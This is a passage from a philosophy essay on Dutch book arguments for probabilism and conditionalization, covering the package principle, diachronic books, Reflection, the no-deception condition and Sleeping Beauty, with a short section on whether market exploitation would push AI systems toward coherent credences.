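The agent with logarithmic utility is an example, even though its credences are coherent. It would pay 219 for a ticket that pays 500 if it rains. Its credence in a dry day is also 0.5, so it would pay 219 for a ticket that pays 500 if it stays dry. Together the tickets pay 500 for certain, so the pair is worth 500, while the separate prices add up to only 438. Once the agent holds the rain ticket, the other ticket insures it against a dry day and is worth 281. The interference can also make a package worse than its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs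 two for the bus. He might take either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but if he took both he might have to walk home.

Small stakes largely remove this kind of interference, and so do stakes in utility, provided the utilities are additive. A second kind is harder to remove. Hájek is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Betting on Labour therefore lowers his credence that he would win a bet on her mood, whatever currency the bets pay in.

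Defenders could allow only packages in which no bet affects the value of another. Hájek replies that this makes the Dutch book theorem false, because an agent's only incoherent credences might concern propositions whose bets do affect each other. Nor can defenders exempt those credences, since probabilism is supposed to hold without exception. Brad Armendt, who defends the Dutch book argument, thinks the principle holds in most cases and that this is enough for the argument's purpose. This seems right for ordinary propositions. Someone who would pay 0.60 for a small ticket on rain and 0.50 for one on a dry day, but not 1.10 for both, needs to explain which ticket changed in value, and usually there is no such explanation.

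Without the principle, the argument still supports two of the axioms, because a single bet can exploit a negative price or a price other than 1 on something certain to happen. It no longer supports additivity, which most of probability theory relies on. An agent could price a ticket on rain at 0.60, a ticket on a dry day at 0.50 and the pair at 1, and no single trade would guarantee it a loss.

The principle looks wrong for infinite packages. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Eating any one piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, but eating them all gets her expelled. She can therefore rationally judge each choice good and the whole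 package bad, which undercuts the Dutch book argument for countable additivity in particular.

### Sure gains and absent bookies

The fourth premise, that openness to a book is a defect, has drawn the most criticism. Hájek's best-known objection is that incoherent prices can guarantee a gain as easily as a loss. If the agent that prices rain at 0.60 and a dry day at 0.50 sells both tickets instead of buying them, it collects 1.10 and pays out 1. He calls this a "Czech book". Only an incoherent agent can get a sure gain at its own betting prices, so by parallel reasoning everyone ought to be incoherent.

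He repairs the argument by changing which bets the agent accepts. So far they have all been at exactly the agent's betting price, which it considers fair. A sensible agent also accepts bets that are better than fair, so the argument should cover bets that are "fair or favourable". Suppose a coherent agent has prices of 0.60 and 0.40. If a bookie offers it the tickets for 0.55 and 0.35, it buys both for 0.90 and is certain to gain 0.10. Coherent and incoherent agents can now both make sure gains, but only incoherent agents can suffer sure losses, because fair or favourable bets never have a negative expected gain under a coherent agent's own probabilities and so can't lose in every outcome. With this change, only the Dutch book gives a reason to prefer one kind of agent to the other.

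The repair restores the asymmetry, but it doesn't show that an incoherent agent will meet a bookie. Hájek observes that only people who go to Venice can die there. That doesn't settle whether to go, which depends on how likely death is and what the trip is worth. Most people correctly believe that no one nearby is waiting to exploit their credences, and those who do meet such a person can decline to trade. A sure loss also isn't the worst thing that can happen to a bettor. Losing a penny for certain is better than taking a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars, which a coherent agent with bad information may well do.

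Even if an agent faced a real and immediate threat of exploitation, that might not show that its beliefs fail to fit together. Hájek cites a comparison by David Christensen. If a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who broke the probability axioms, breaking them would be unwise, but the torture would not be evidence about whether the victims' beliefs fit together.

### The book as a sign of inconsistency

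Defenders have mostly responded by giving up the practical reading, on which incoherence is a fault because it loses money. They argue instead that the bookie's profit only illustrates an inconsistency in how the agent evaluates its options. This reading goes back to Ramsey's remark that the choices of an agent with incoherent credences would depend on the form in which the options were offered. Brian Skyrms developed the idea in the 1980s, and Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time.

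The agent in the earlier football example priced the same payout at 0.75 as two separate tickets and at 0.70 as one combined ticket, so it valued one arrangement differently depending on how it was described. This inconsistency exists whether or not there is a bookie and whether or not the agent ever bets, so the objections from refusal, absent bookies and sure gains lose their force.

Another objection is that treating the two separate tickets as the same option as the combined one assumes the package principle again. An agent that undervalues a single logical truth, perhaps a theorem whose proof it hasn't seen, may have made only one evaluation, so it is hard to see how its mind is divided. Two sentences can also be logically equivalent without the agent being in a position to notice, and Hájek asks whether valuing them differently is then a contradiction or merely an oversight. The difference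 hardly matters for an ideal reasoner, but it does for anyone with limited time, who cannot check every equivalence.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, raises a different objection, that a fault in how an agent values options is a fault in its preferences. Someone who is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow" has surely made a mistake about the weather, and would have made it even if they wanted nothing and never chose anything. The reply that credences just are dispositions to prefer certain bets doesn't convince him. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that credences explain much more than betting preferences. A person who becomes more confident that there is a stranger in the house becomes more afraid, an athlete who expects to fail performs worse, and patients who are confident in a medicine often improve even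 when it is a placebo. He sees no reason to define a credence only by its role in setting prices.

He wants to keep the Dutch book argument without defining credence as a willingness to bet. In his version, a credence of 2/3 *sanctions* a bet at odds of 2 to 1 as fair. Other things being equal, it justifies judging the bet fair, without causing the agent to bet or being a willingness to bet. If one set of beliefs sanctions bets that together guarantee a loss, and anyone could work this out without knowing how the world is, then the beliefs themselves are defective. He later restricted the first step to "simple agents", who value only money and value each unit equally, and then argued that beliefs that are defective in a simple agent are defective in anyone.

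The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with something the agent values, so the simple agent's defect may lie in the combination. Its conclusion is narrower and seems about right. If an agent's credences guide its evaluation of options by the standard expectation rule, then incoherence is a defect in that system of evaluation, and one can find it by examining the agent alone. The Dutch book doesn't establish whether a rational agent must connect its credences to options in this way.

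*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani, 2015) gives a more exact account of the inconsistency. Under a standard definition in logic, a set of sentences is consistent if they are all true under some interpretation, where an interpretation may give any meaning to the non-logical words. "All pencils are fish" is absurd but consistent, because it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. Adding "there is a pencil that is not a fish" makes the set inconsistent, since no choice of meanings makes both sentences true. Mahtani likewise counts an agent as incoherent if and only if it would accept as fair some set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the sentences the bets are about.

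Her example of an incoherent agent has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. Tickets on both claims cost the agent 1.10 in total and return 1, whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. She contrasts this agent with Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but who is only 80% sure that this is her credence. A bookie who can see Charlotte's credences pays her 0.80 for a ticket that returns 1 if her credence is 0.75, so she is certain to lose 0.20. On the older understanding, this is a Dutch book, and imperfect self-knowledge would count as incoherence. But if "credence" meant, say, half of what it now means, the sentence on the ticket would be false and Charlotte would keep the 0.80, so on her account Charlotte isn't incoherent.

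The same test resolves a problem case for the converse theorem, the agent that prices "nothing is both red and green all over" at 0.90. If "red" meant round and "green" meant wooden, the sentence would be false and the agent would win, so by Mahtani's standard it has made no logical error. Her account thus specifies which sure losses are a sign of inconsistency, and an agent faces such losses exactly when its prices violate the axioms. The argument still depends on the earlier premises that the agent regards bets at its credences as fair, both individually and together.

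### Would exploitation push AI systems towards coherence?

On the practical reading, a loss that nobody inflicts is a weak reason for a person to change their credences. But the argument might still support a prediction that if some agents do face bookies, and incoherence costs them money, whoever builds or selects such agents will tend to end up with coherent ones.

Writers on AI safety have made a broader version of this argument for over fifteen years. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reconstructs it as follows: certain theorems show that any agent that doesn't act as if it is maximizing expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another it could have chosen; sufficiently advanced systems won't do that, so they will act as if they are maximizing expected utility. The part about probabilities is easier to defend than the whole. If a system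 quotes prices on thousands of related events in a prediction market, other traders' programs can search its quotes for Dutch books all day and take a small riskless profit on each. Its owners will see the losses and either fix the system or replace it with one that loses less.

The philosopher Adam Bales has criticized the broad argument, and several of his points apply to probabilities too. Immunity to exploitation has no value if the exploitation would never happen. Incoherent prices cost a system money only if other parties know the prices, want to exploit them and can place the bets. Those conditions hold in the prediction market, but not for a system that summarizes medical records and occasionally mentions a probability.

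Someone can also take money from a system by lying to it or by knowing more than it does. The book against the language model's three stock-return prices in *Dutch Books for Language Models* yields about 0.011 per unit staked. A trader who knows that an event has a probability of 0.70, and can buy the ticket at 0.60, expects to gain 0.10 per ticket. Only the first profit is certain, but a trading fee of 0.02 per unit would eliminate it and leave most of the second. A developer with limited effort to spend might therefore do better to improve the system's forecasts than to make them consistent, and Bales counts that forgone improvement as a drawback of coherence. Another drawback is that checking many related claims for coherence can be computationally intractable.

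Bales thinks a weaker claim may still hold, namely that this pressure brings advanced systems closer to unexploitable behaviour, mainly in the situations they meet most often and where exploitation is a serious risk. For probabilities, this would mean fairly coherent prices on heavily traded questions and no particular tendency towards coherence elsewhere.

Thornley questions how much would follow even if the pressure were strong. He points out that Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's credences but not its preferences. A system could have coherent probabilities and still not act as if maximizing expected utility, because that also requires complete preferences, which means that for any two options, it must prefer one or be indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent, a small improvement to either option breaks the tie. Thornley describes agents with *preferential gaps*. Such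 an agent has no preference between two options and still has none after a small improvement to one of them.

A spread between buying and selling prices behaves this way. An agent that buys rain tickets for up to 0.55 and sells them from 0.65 has no preference between a ticket and 0.60 in cash, and still has none if the cash is cut to 0.59. Yet it avoids sure loss as long as some probability distribution fits between its prices. So the threat of a Dutch book pushes the agent only towards a range of probabilities for rain that is compatible with its other ranges, not towards a single probability. The agent doesn't have to change its credences at all if it can keep track of its bets and decline any new one that would lock in a loss. This policy matters more when the bets come one after another.

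The pressure also acts on the prices at which a system trades, which may differ from the probabilities its model produces. Its owners could use a linear program to find the coherent prices nearest to the model's answers, and quote those. Traders would then find no Dutch book, even though the model's answers would still be incoherent.

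## Bets placed one after another

The London agent prices a ticket on rain at 0.60 and a ticket on a dry day at 0.50. These prices are already incoherent, so a bookie can sell the agent both tickets at once. Philosophers call this kind of Dutch book *synchronic*. A *diachronic* Dutch book includes at least one bet at a price the agent doesn't have yet, so it works only if the agent's prices change in the meantime. Diachronic books are the basis for the claim that credences ought to change in one particular way when evidence comes in, and that claim is more disputed than probabilism.

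Even a synchronic book can fail if the bookie spreads out the bets, because the agent may foresee the sure loss and decline the last one. Suppose the agent buys the rain ticket for 0.60 at noon, and the bookie offers it the dry ticket for 0.50 at three o'clock. By then the agent can take into account the ticket it already holds. If it buys the second ticket, it will have paid 1.10 for a certain return of 1. If it declines, it keeps an ordinary gamble that will gain 0.40 or lose 0.60.

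Declining avoids the loss but doesn't make the agent's prices consistent. If the bookie had started with the dry ticket, the agent would have bought it and refused the rain ticket, so which ticket it holds depends on the order of the offers.

### The Lewis–Teller book

An agent whose betting prices change over time can easily suffer a sure loss without being at fault. In Mahtani's example, an agent has a credence of 0.50 in the morning that the cricket will be cancelled, and dark clouds raise it to 0.75 by lunchtime. A bookie who buys a ticket from the agent in the morning that pays 1 if the cricket is cancelled, and sells it back at lunch, gains 0.25 whether or not the match is played. The agent has done nothing wrong, and the bookie was lucky, because the price would have fallen if the sky had cleared. To show that the agent is at fault, the bookie needs a *Dutch strategy*, a plan fixed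 at the outset that takes money from the agent whatever the agent later learns.

David Lewis devised such a strategy, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. It applies to agents that plan to depart from *conditionalization*, the rule that on learning E and nothing more, the new credence in H should equal the old credence in H given E. (The old credence in H given E is the credence in "H and E" divided by the credence in E.)

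Let E be that a new drug succeeds in its trial, and H that the regulator approves it this year. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in H given E. But it plans to price a ticket on H at only 0.60 if the trial succeeds, perhaps because it distrusts good news. Its credences today may be perfectly coherent. The bookie then makes three trades:

1. Before the result is out, the agent buys a unit bet on H *conditional on E* for 0.80. If the trial fails, the bet lapses and the agent gets its 0.80 back.
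2. At the same time, the agent pays 0.10 for a side bet that returns 0.20 if the trial succeeds.
3. If the trial succeeds, the agent sells the bookie a unit bet on H for 0.60, its new price.

| Outcome | Conditional bet at 0.80 | Side bet | Sale at 0.60 | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial fails | 0 | −0.10 | no sale | −0.10 |
| Success, then approval | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Success, no approval | −0.80 | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.10 |

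Each bet looks fair to the agent when the bookie offers it. By the agent's credences, the conditional bet has a 0.4 chance of gaining 0.20 and a 0.1 chance of losing 0.80, so its expected value is zero. The side bet has an even chance of returning 0.20, so it is worth 0.10. After a success, the agent will think a ticket on H is worth 0.60.

Without the side bet, the agent would break even if the trial failed and lose 0.20 if it succeeded, since it would have bought at 0.80 and sold at 0.60. The side bet costs 0.10 in either case and pays 0.20 if the trial succeeds, which offsets the loss on the other bets, so the agent is certain to lose 0.10. In general, if the agent has credence e in E and credence c in H given E, and its planned price q is below c, the side bet costs e(c − q) and pays c − q if E occurs. The agent then loses e(c − q) whether or not E occurs, which in the example is 0.5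 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The conditional bet can be replaced by two ordinary bets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Here they would be a unit bet on "E and H" for 0.40 and a bet, also for 0.40, that pays 0.80 if the trial fails. Together they cost 0.80 and return that amount if the trial fails.

If the planned price is too high, the bookie takes the other side of the trades in H. Mahtani's example is Fred, a science student with a pet hypothesis. He has a credence of 0.2 that his experiment will give a favourable result and 0.7 in the hypothesis given that result, but the excitement of getting it will raise his credence in the hypothesis to 0.9. He sells the conditional bet at 0.70, buys at 0.90 after a favourable result, and pays 0.04 for a side bet that returns 0.20 in that case, so he loses 0.04 whatever the result.

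Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that no Dutch strategy works against a coherent agent that conditionalizes. If the drug agent's price for H after a success will be 0.80, a bet on H at that later price is equivalent to a conditional bet that the agent would accept today. Any series of bets over time therefore amounts to a set of bets at today's prices, which are coherent.

### A known plan and a known list of lessons

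The bookie decides whether to buy or sell at the first step based on what the agent's price will be at the last. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this works only if the agent has a fixed plan. An agent with no plan may also reach a price of 0.60 after a success, which departs from conditionalization just as far, but nobody could have arranged in advance to profit from it. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* (2019), notes that agents who pick their new credences at random also escape the Lewis–Teller book. So the book shows at most that an agent shouldn't plan to depart from conditionalization, not that it must have a plan.

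The bookie can sometimes exploit an agent that has no firm plan for its later prices. Suppose the drug agent is only 90% sure that its price after a success will be 0.60. The bookie can replace E in the first two bets with "the trial succeeds and the agent's price for H is then 0.60", to which the agent assigns a credence of 0.45. If the agent's credence in H given this longer statement is still 0.8, the agent loses 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 in every outcome. This version also fails against an agent with no definite credences about its own future prices.

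The bookie also needs a complete list of everything the agent might learn. In the drug example, the agent will hear either that the trial succeeded or that it failed. If the trial could succeed without the agent hearing about it, the bookie couldn't count on the sale at 0.60.

Gallow's main point is that the items on this list must also exclude one another. If they overlap, a bookie can exploit an agent *because* it conditionalizes. He mentions the Monty Hall problem as a case of this kind. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides a car. The host knows where the car is and will open door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat. The contestant will therefore learn either "the car is not behind door 2" or "the car is not behind door 3". Both statements are true if the car is behind door 1.

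A contestant who conditionalizes on "door 2 hides a goat" or on "door 3 hides a goat" will raise the credence for door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 in either case. A bookie who foresees this can buy a ticket on door 1 from the contestant for 1/3 and sell it back for 1/2, for a sure gain of 1/6. The usual solution is to conditionalize on which door the host opened. He opens exactly one of the two, so "he opened door 2" and "he opened door 3" can't both be true. If he chooses at random when both doors hide goats, the credence for door 1 stays at 1/3.

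Gallow argues that this solution isn't always available, because someone can learn a fact without being in a position to learn that this is all they have learned. This may be true of people who read about an experiment they didn't design, since they could have heard nothing about it. He concludes that the Dutch book argument conflicts with conditionalization as philosophers usually understand it, where the right response to evidence depends only on the agent's earlier credences and the evidence it received. Whether a response exposes the agent to a sure loss also depends on what the agent might have learned instead.

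According to Gallow, Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent would always face a list of mutually exclusive lessons. This standard is hard for people to meet, because they mishear things and forget where they heard them. An agent with a complete log of its inputs comes closer, because it can conditionalize on having received this message and no other.

Evidence may also leave an agent uncertain. Suppose the drug agent hears a rumour of success that raises its credence in E from 0.5 to 0.9. Under Richard Jeffrey's generalization of the rule, the agent keeps its credences in H given success and given failure, and averages them using its new credences in success and failure as weights. If the conditional credences are 0.8 and 0.2, its new credence in H is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Skyrms constructed a Dutch strategy for this case by supposing that the agent later learns the result.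 If the agent plans to let the rumour change its credence in H given success from 0.8 to 0.6, the bookie can make the same three trades as before. Like Lewis's strategy, this one depends on the agent having a plan and on a known range of possible evidence.

### Van Fraassen's Reflection principle

When the drug agent was only 90% sure of its plan, the bookie had to bet partly on the agent's own future price. Van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a book like this needs no mention of a trial or of any other evidence. It applies to every agent that violates a principle he called *Reflection*. For any proposition H, any future time t and any number r, the principle requires that

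P(H given that the agent's credence in H at time t will be r) = r.

The agent's current credence in H, given that its later credence in H will be 0.9, should also be 0.9.

This is sensible if the later credence will be better informed. Suppose the drug agent drops its odd plan and intends to conditionalize, and that its credence in approval is 0.8 given success and 0.2 given failure. Its credence in approval is 0.5 today and will be 0.8 or 0.2 after the result. It will be 0.8 if and only if the trial succeeds, and the agent's credence today in approval given success is already 0.8. An agent satisfies Reflection if it is certain that it will learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true, forget nothing and conditionalize.

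It is harder to see why agents should obey Reflection when they expect their credences to change in some other way. Mahtani describes Delia, who has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. Delia thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and have a credence of 0.9 in the same claim. Being drunk is no evidence about kebabs, so her current credence conditional on this happening is still 0.7, but Reflection requires it to be 0.9.

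The book against her has the same numbers as Fred's. At the start of the evening she pays 0.04 for a bet that returns 0.20 if her credence at ten is 0.9, and sells a bet on kebabs being healthy, conditional on that credence, for 0.70. If her credence doesn't rise to 0.9, she loses 0.04 on the first bet and the second lapses. If it does, she buys a bet on kebabs at ten for 0.90. She then gains 0.16 on the first bet and loses 0.20 on the other two, for a net loss of 0.04.

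Delia could satisfy Reflection by trusting her drunken judgement, or by becoming certain that she won't reach 0.9, but either would be worse than what she does now. The counterexamples in the literature are similar. William Talbott imagines someone who ate spaghetti last night and has a credence of 0.99 that she did. She has spaghetti about one night in ten, so a year from now, when she has forgotten the meal, her credence will probably be 0.1. Reflection would require her to doubt today what she ate yesterday because she expects to forget it. Christensen imagines a man who has taken a drug whose only effect will be to make him believe, in an hour, that he can fly. Supposing that the drug works shouldn't raise his credence that he can fly.

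If a Dutch strategy can be used against these people, either they are irrational after all or exposure to a Dutch strategy doesn't always indicate a fault. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), takes the second view and distinguishes *incoherence* from *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one is or will be incoherent. To tell them apart, Briggs checks whether the same bets would still lose in worlds where the agent's credences are different. Delia's bets wouldn't, because if she held all three but her credence at ten was not 0.9 and kebabs were healthy, she would lose 0.04 on the first bet, the second would lapse, and she would gain 0.10 on the third.

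Mahtani objects that on the ordinary meaning of "possible world" Fred passes this test too. If he held all his bets in a world where the result was unfavourable but his hypothesis was true, he would also gain 0.06. Briggs avoids this by counting only worlds in which the agent's evidence is true, but Mahtani thinks the test then misclassifies some coherent agents.

Her own test does separate the two cases. On that test, a book shows incoherence only if it loses under every interpretation of the sentences. Whether Delia's second bet stands depends on what the sentence "my credence at ten will be 0.9" means, while whether the bookie offers the third depends on what Delia's credence is. If "credence" meant something else, one of those bets could be in force without the other, and she might win. Fred's trades in his hypothesis stand or lapse together, whatever the sentences mean.

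Even so, Mahtani leaves open whether conditionalization is a requirement of rationality. Someone who is certain today that they are eating meatballs, but has forgotten it a year later, has failed to conditionalize but is not incoherent. She suggests that the rule may need to cover only agents that haven't lost evidence. The bookie would then be allowed to know how the agent would respond to new evidence, but not what it would forget.

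Richard Pettigrew blames the updating plan. He argues that an agent that violates Reflection can't also be going to conditionalize, so the bookie exploits the departure from conditionalization. This seems right about Fred, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a bookie can exploit people like Delia whether or not they have adopted any updating rule.

### Earlier and later selves

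Christensen (1991), in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs*, draws a more sweeping conclusion by comparing one person at two times with two people whose credences differ. If Anna prices a ticket on rain at 0.60 and Ben prices it at 0.40, a bookie can sell one to Anna, buy one from Ben, and gain 0.20 whether or not it rains. Anna and Ben together are certain to lose, but neither has to be irrational, because they may have seen different forecasts or read the same one differently. Christensen asks why a book against one person who disagrees with their later self should show irrationality if a book against two people who disagree doesn't.

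The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from how a person is related to their later self. Delia at seven shares a bank account with Delia at ten, whereas Anna and Ben have separate accounts. But married couples share accounts too, and this gives them a reason to check with each other before betting, not a reason to agree about the weather. A later self also usually knows everything the earlier self knew and more, while Ben may not know everything Anna knows. This is a good reason to defer to a later self in ordinary cases, but it doesn't apply in exactly the cases that cause trouble for Reflection.

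A third difference is that people decide, to some extent, how their later selves will respond to evidence. The drug agent has a credence of 0.8 in approval given success, and at the same time plans to price approval at 0.60 on learning of success. If the plan is a decision about how to respond to the evidence, it conflicts with what the agent now thinks the evidence supports. This conflict exists before the trial reports and involves only the agent's present self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point and regards the conflict as a defect, though a less obvious kind of inconsistency than breaking the probability axioms.

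But the agent may only be making a forecast. Anna may know that Ben will price approval at 0.60 if the trial succeeds, and disagree with him, without any conflict among her own beliefs. Delia is likewise making a forecast when she predicts her drunken credence, and so is Fred, if he knows how excitable he is and would prefer not to be. The bookie makes the same profit whether the agent has forecast the later price or chosen it, because the bookie only needs to know what that price will be. Christensen's comparison therefore seems right only for agents that foresee a departure from conditionalization without having chosen it.

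Some philosophers go further and hold that the requirements of rationality apply to a person only at a single time. On their view, conditionalization can only be a rule about the plans or conditional judgements a person has at that time, which is roughly what the Lewis–Teller Dutch book supports anyway.

### Myopic, forward-looking and resolute choice

So far the drug agent has accepted each bet as it was offered, though it could have worked out the result of the whole series at the start. Whether the bookie can exploit the agent depends on how the agent chooses when it expects its credences to change. A *myopic* agent judges each offer by its current credences and ignores what it will do later, so it accepts all three bets and loses 0.10.

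A *forward-looking* agent, which the literature calls "sophisticated", reasons backwards from the end. The drug agent can predict that after a success it will sell for 0.60. Taking the first two bets would therefore guarantee a loss of 0.10, while declining them would lose nothing, so it declines. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, traces this objection to Isaac Levi, who raised it in 1987, and to Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*. If they are right, an agent can plan to depart from conditionalization and still avoid the Lewis–Teller book, as long as it foresees the book. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, reports that almost everyone prefers the forward-looking policy to the myopic one.

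Skyrms replied that the classic argument contains no formal mistake. He formulated a stricter standard that treats the bets as a sequence of decisions, and found that the argument for conditionalization still holds. The drug example shows how a bookie can exploit an agent that looks ahead. Declining the first bets protects the agent only if the bookie then offers no more bets. Suppose instead that the bookie will offer 0.60 for a ticket on H after a success, whether or not the agent took the earlier bets. The agent knows that it will accept.

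| Outcome | Agent takes the first two bets | Agent declines them |
|---|---|---|
| Trial fails | −0.10 | 0 |
| Success, then approval | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Success, no approval | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Average at the agent's credences today | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The two options now look equally bad to the agent, because it is going to sell a ticket it now values at 0.80 for 0.60. If the bookie takes 0.01 off the price of the side bet, the agent prefers to take the first two bets, and it is then certain to lose 0.09. The bookie could also skip those bets and offer to cancel the later sale for a fee of 0.09. The agent would pay the fee and lose the same amount without placing a bet.

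Paying such a fee can be reasonable. Delia might pay a friend a little to look after her wallet, just as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens could change his mind. Paying is odd only for an agent that could avoid the fee by changing its plan. The drug agent would be paying to stop itself from doing what it has decided to do.

Maher denies that Reflection is a requirement of rationality and regards the Dutch book argument for it as fallacious. But he also argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to *implement* a change of credence that violates Reflection. Conditionalization then holds under those conditions, though not universally. The man in Christensen's example may expect the drug to make him believe that he can fly, but it would usually be irrational for him to take it in order to acquire that belief. Skyrms thought that by the end of the exchange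 he, Levi and Maher substantially agreed, apart from differences of emphasis and terminology.

A *resolute* agent chooses a whole course of action at the start and keeps to it, even if its later credences favour something else. It might take the first two bets on the drug and resolve not to sell its ticket for less than 0.80. It then loses 0.10 if the trial fails, gains 0.30 if the drug succeeds and is approved, and loses 0.70 if the drug succeeds but isn't approved. By its initial credences these average to zero, and it isn't certain to lose money. The bookie can't exploit this agent by offering further bets as long as its resolution holds, though a resolution can fail, as Delia's might after several drinks.

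The London agent that refused its second ticket could follow a limited version of this policy and turn down only those trades that would lock in a loss. After a success, a drug agent with the same policy would refuse 0.65 for a ticket that it now thinks is worth 0.60, because it once paid 0.80 for it. This can look strange at the time, since the 0.80 is gone whether it sells or not. The fully resolute agent has a better reason to refuse, because it is carrying out the plan that looked best before the result came in. But it avoids a sure loss by ignoring its new credence whenever it trades. It will refuse any offer for H below 0.80, just as it would if it had conditionalized, so a bookie who saw only its bets would conclude that its credence in approval was 0.8.

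## What the bookie may know: the no-deception condition

The bookies so far have known the agent's prices, and sometimes its plans, but not tomorrow's weather. Without some limit on what the bookie knows, a sure loss would not show that the agent's prices are incoherent. Suppose an agent prices rain in London at 0.60 and a dry day at 0.40, and the bookie already knows tomorrow's weather. If it will rain, the bookie sells the agent the dry ticket for 0.40. If it will stay dry, the bookie sells the agent the rain ticket for 0.60. The agent loses either way, although its prices are coherent and each ticket was acceptable to it. The same trick works on anyone who prices rain strictly between 0 and 1.

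This doesn't contradict the converse Dutch book theorem, which covers only bets whose stakes are the same in every outcome. In the linear program, the bookie has one stake bᵢ for each event i. A bookie who knows the result can choose different stakes for each atom j, and so can always pick the ticket that will lose.

The *no-deception condition* rules this out by requiring that the bookie's plan need no information that the agent lacks. In practice, the bookie must make the same offer in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. The London agent can't tell today whether tomorrow will be wet, so a plan that sells it different tickets in the two cases fails. The bookie may know the weather, as long as the plan would work just as well without that knowledge.

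| What the bookie knows | May the plan depend on it? |
|---|---|
| The outcome of the event | No, if the agent doesn't know it |
| When and where the agent is answering | Only if the agent knows this too |
| The agent's prices | Yes, if the agent knows its own prices |
| Which other bets the agent has taken | Yes, if the agent knows of them; otherwise it depends on how one states the condition |

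Agents usually know their own prices, but Charlotte, in Mahtani's example, is unsure of her own credence. The bookie who exploits her must know something about her that she doesn't know herself, so the no-deception condition rules out this Dutch book.

### Knowledge or deception

Philosophers disagree about whether the condition should mention the bookie's knowledge. Briggs argues that it shouldn't, because a bookie can deceive someone by accident (*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, 2009, a thesis whose chapter "Putting a Value on Beauty" was published separately in 2010). On this view, the condition requires that the agent be willing to accept each bet even when fully informed about its terms and how the bookie will come to offer it.

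Suppose a ticket machine has a faulty switch that damp air trips before rain, so that it sells only dry tickets when rain is coming and only rain tickets when it isn't. Customers lose every time, just as they would to someone who had seen tomorrow's weather, but nobody has noticed the fault, so the owner knows no more than they do. A customer who knew about the switch would treat the offer of a dry ticket as a sign of rain and pay much less for it. The losses therefore come from the customers' ignorance of how the machine works, and their prices may be coherent.

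Unlike a comparison of what the owner and the customers know, the practical check gives the right answer here, because the machine makes different offers in situations that its customers can't tell apart.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday night and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening a drug erases her memory of it, so she can't tell what day it is when she wakes. Beauty knows all this in advance. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

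Adam Elga argued for 1/3. Beauty may be in any of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. The two awakenings after tails are indistinguishable to her, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. She should therefore give all three situations the same credence. David Lewis argued for 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up and has since learned nothing relevant to how the coin landed. Philosophers call the two camps *thirders* and *halfers*.

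*Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) uses a Dutch book to argue for 1/3. A halfer bets 15 on tails at even odds on Sunday, and 10 on heads at even odds each time she wakes. Each bet is fair at a credence of 1/2.

| Coin | Sunday's bet on tails | Monday's bet on heads | Tuesday's bet on heads | Beauty's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −15 | +10 | none | −5 |
| Tails | +15 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

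Briggs gives the same stakes, with a tiny bonus on each bet so that Beauty has a positive reason to accept it.

A bookie who stayed awake would learn on Tuesday how the coin had landed, because Beauty wakes that day only if it landed tails. Hitchcock therefore has the bookie sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty. The bookie can't tell the awakenings apart either, and so must offer the same bet at each. A bookie who knew the day could win the same money by following the same plan, but the shared sleep makes it clear that the plan doesn't depend on knowing the day.

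A book against thirders, which Briggs attributes to Joseph Halpern, fails this test. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 if the coin lands heads. On Monday her credence in heads is 1/3, so she sells an identical ticket for 10 and appears certain to lose 5. But if the coin lands tails and the bookie also buys a ticket on Tuesday, Beauty collects 10 twice and ends up 5 ahead. To be sure of winning, the bookie must make the offer only on Monday, which requires knowing the day. Beauty must also not know about this policy. If she did, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday, her credence in heads would return to 1/2, and she would want 15 for the ticket.

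Suppose that Beauty buys a ticket on heads for p at each awakening. She gains 1 − p after heads and loses 2p after tails, because tails wakes her twice and she buys two tickets. Heads and tails are equally likely, so she breaks even on average only if 1 − p = 2p, which gives p = 1/3. At any other price, the bookie can combine the awakening bets with an even-odds bet on Sunday and lock in a profit.

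### From Beauty's price to her credence

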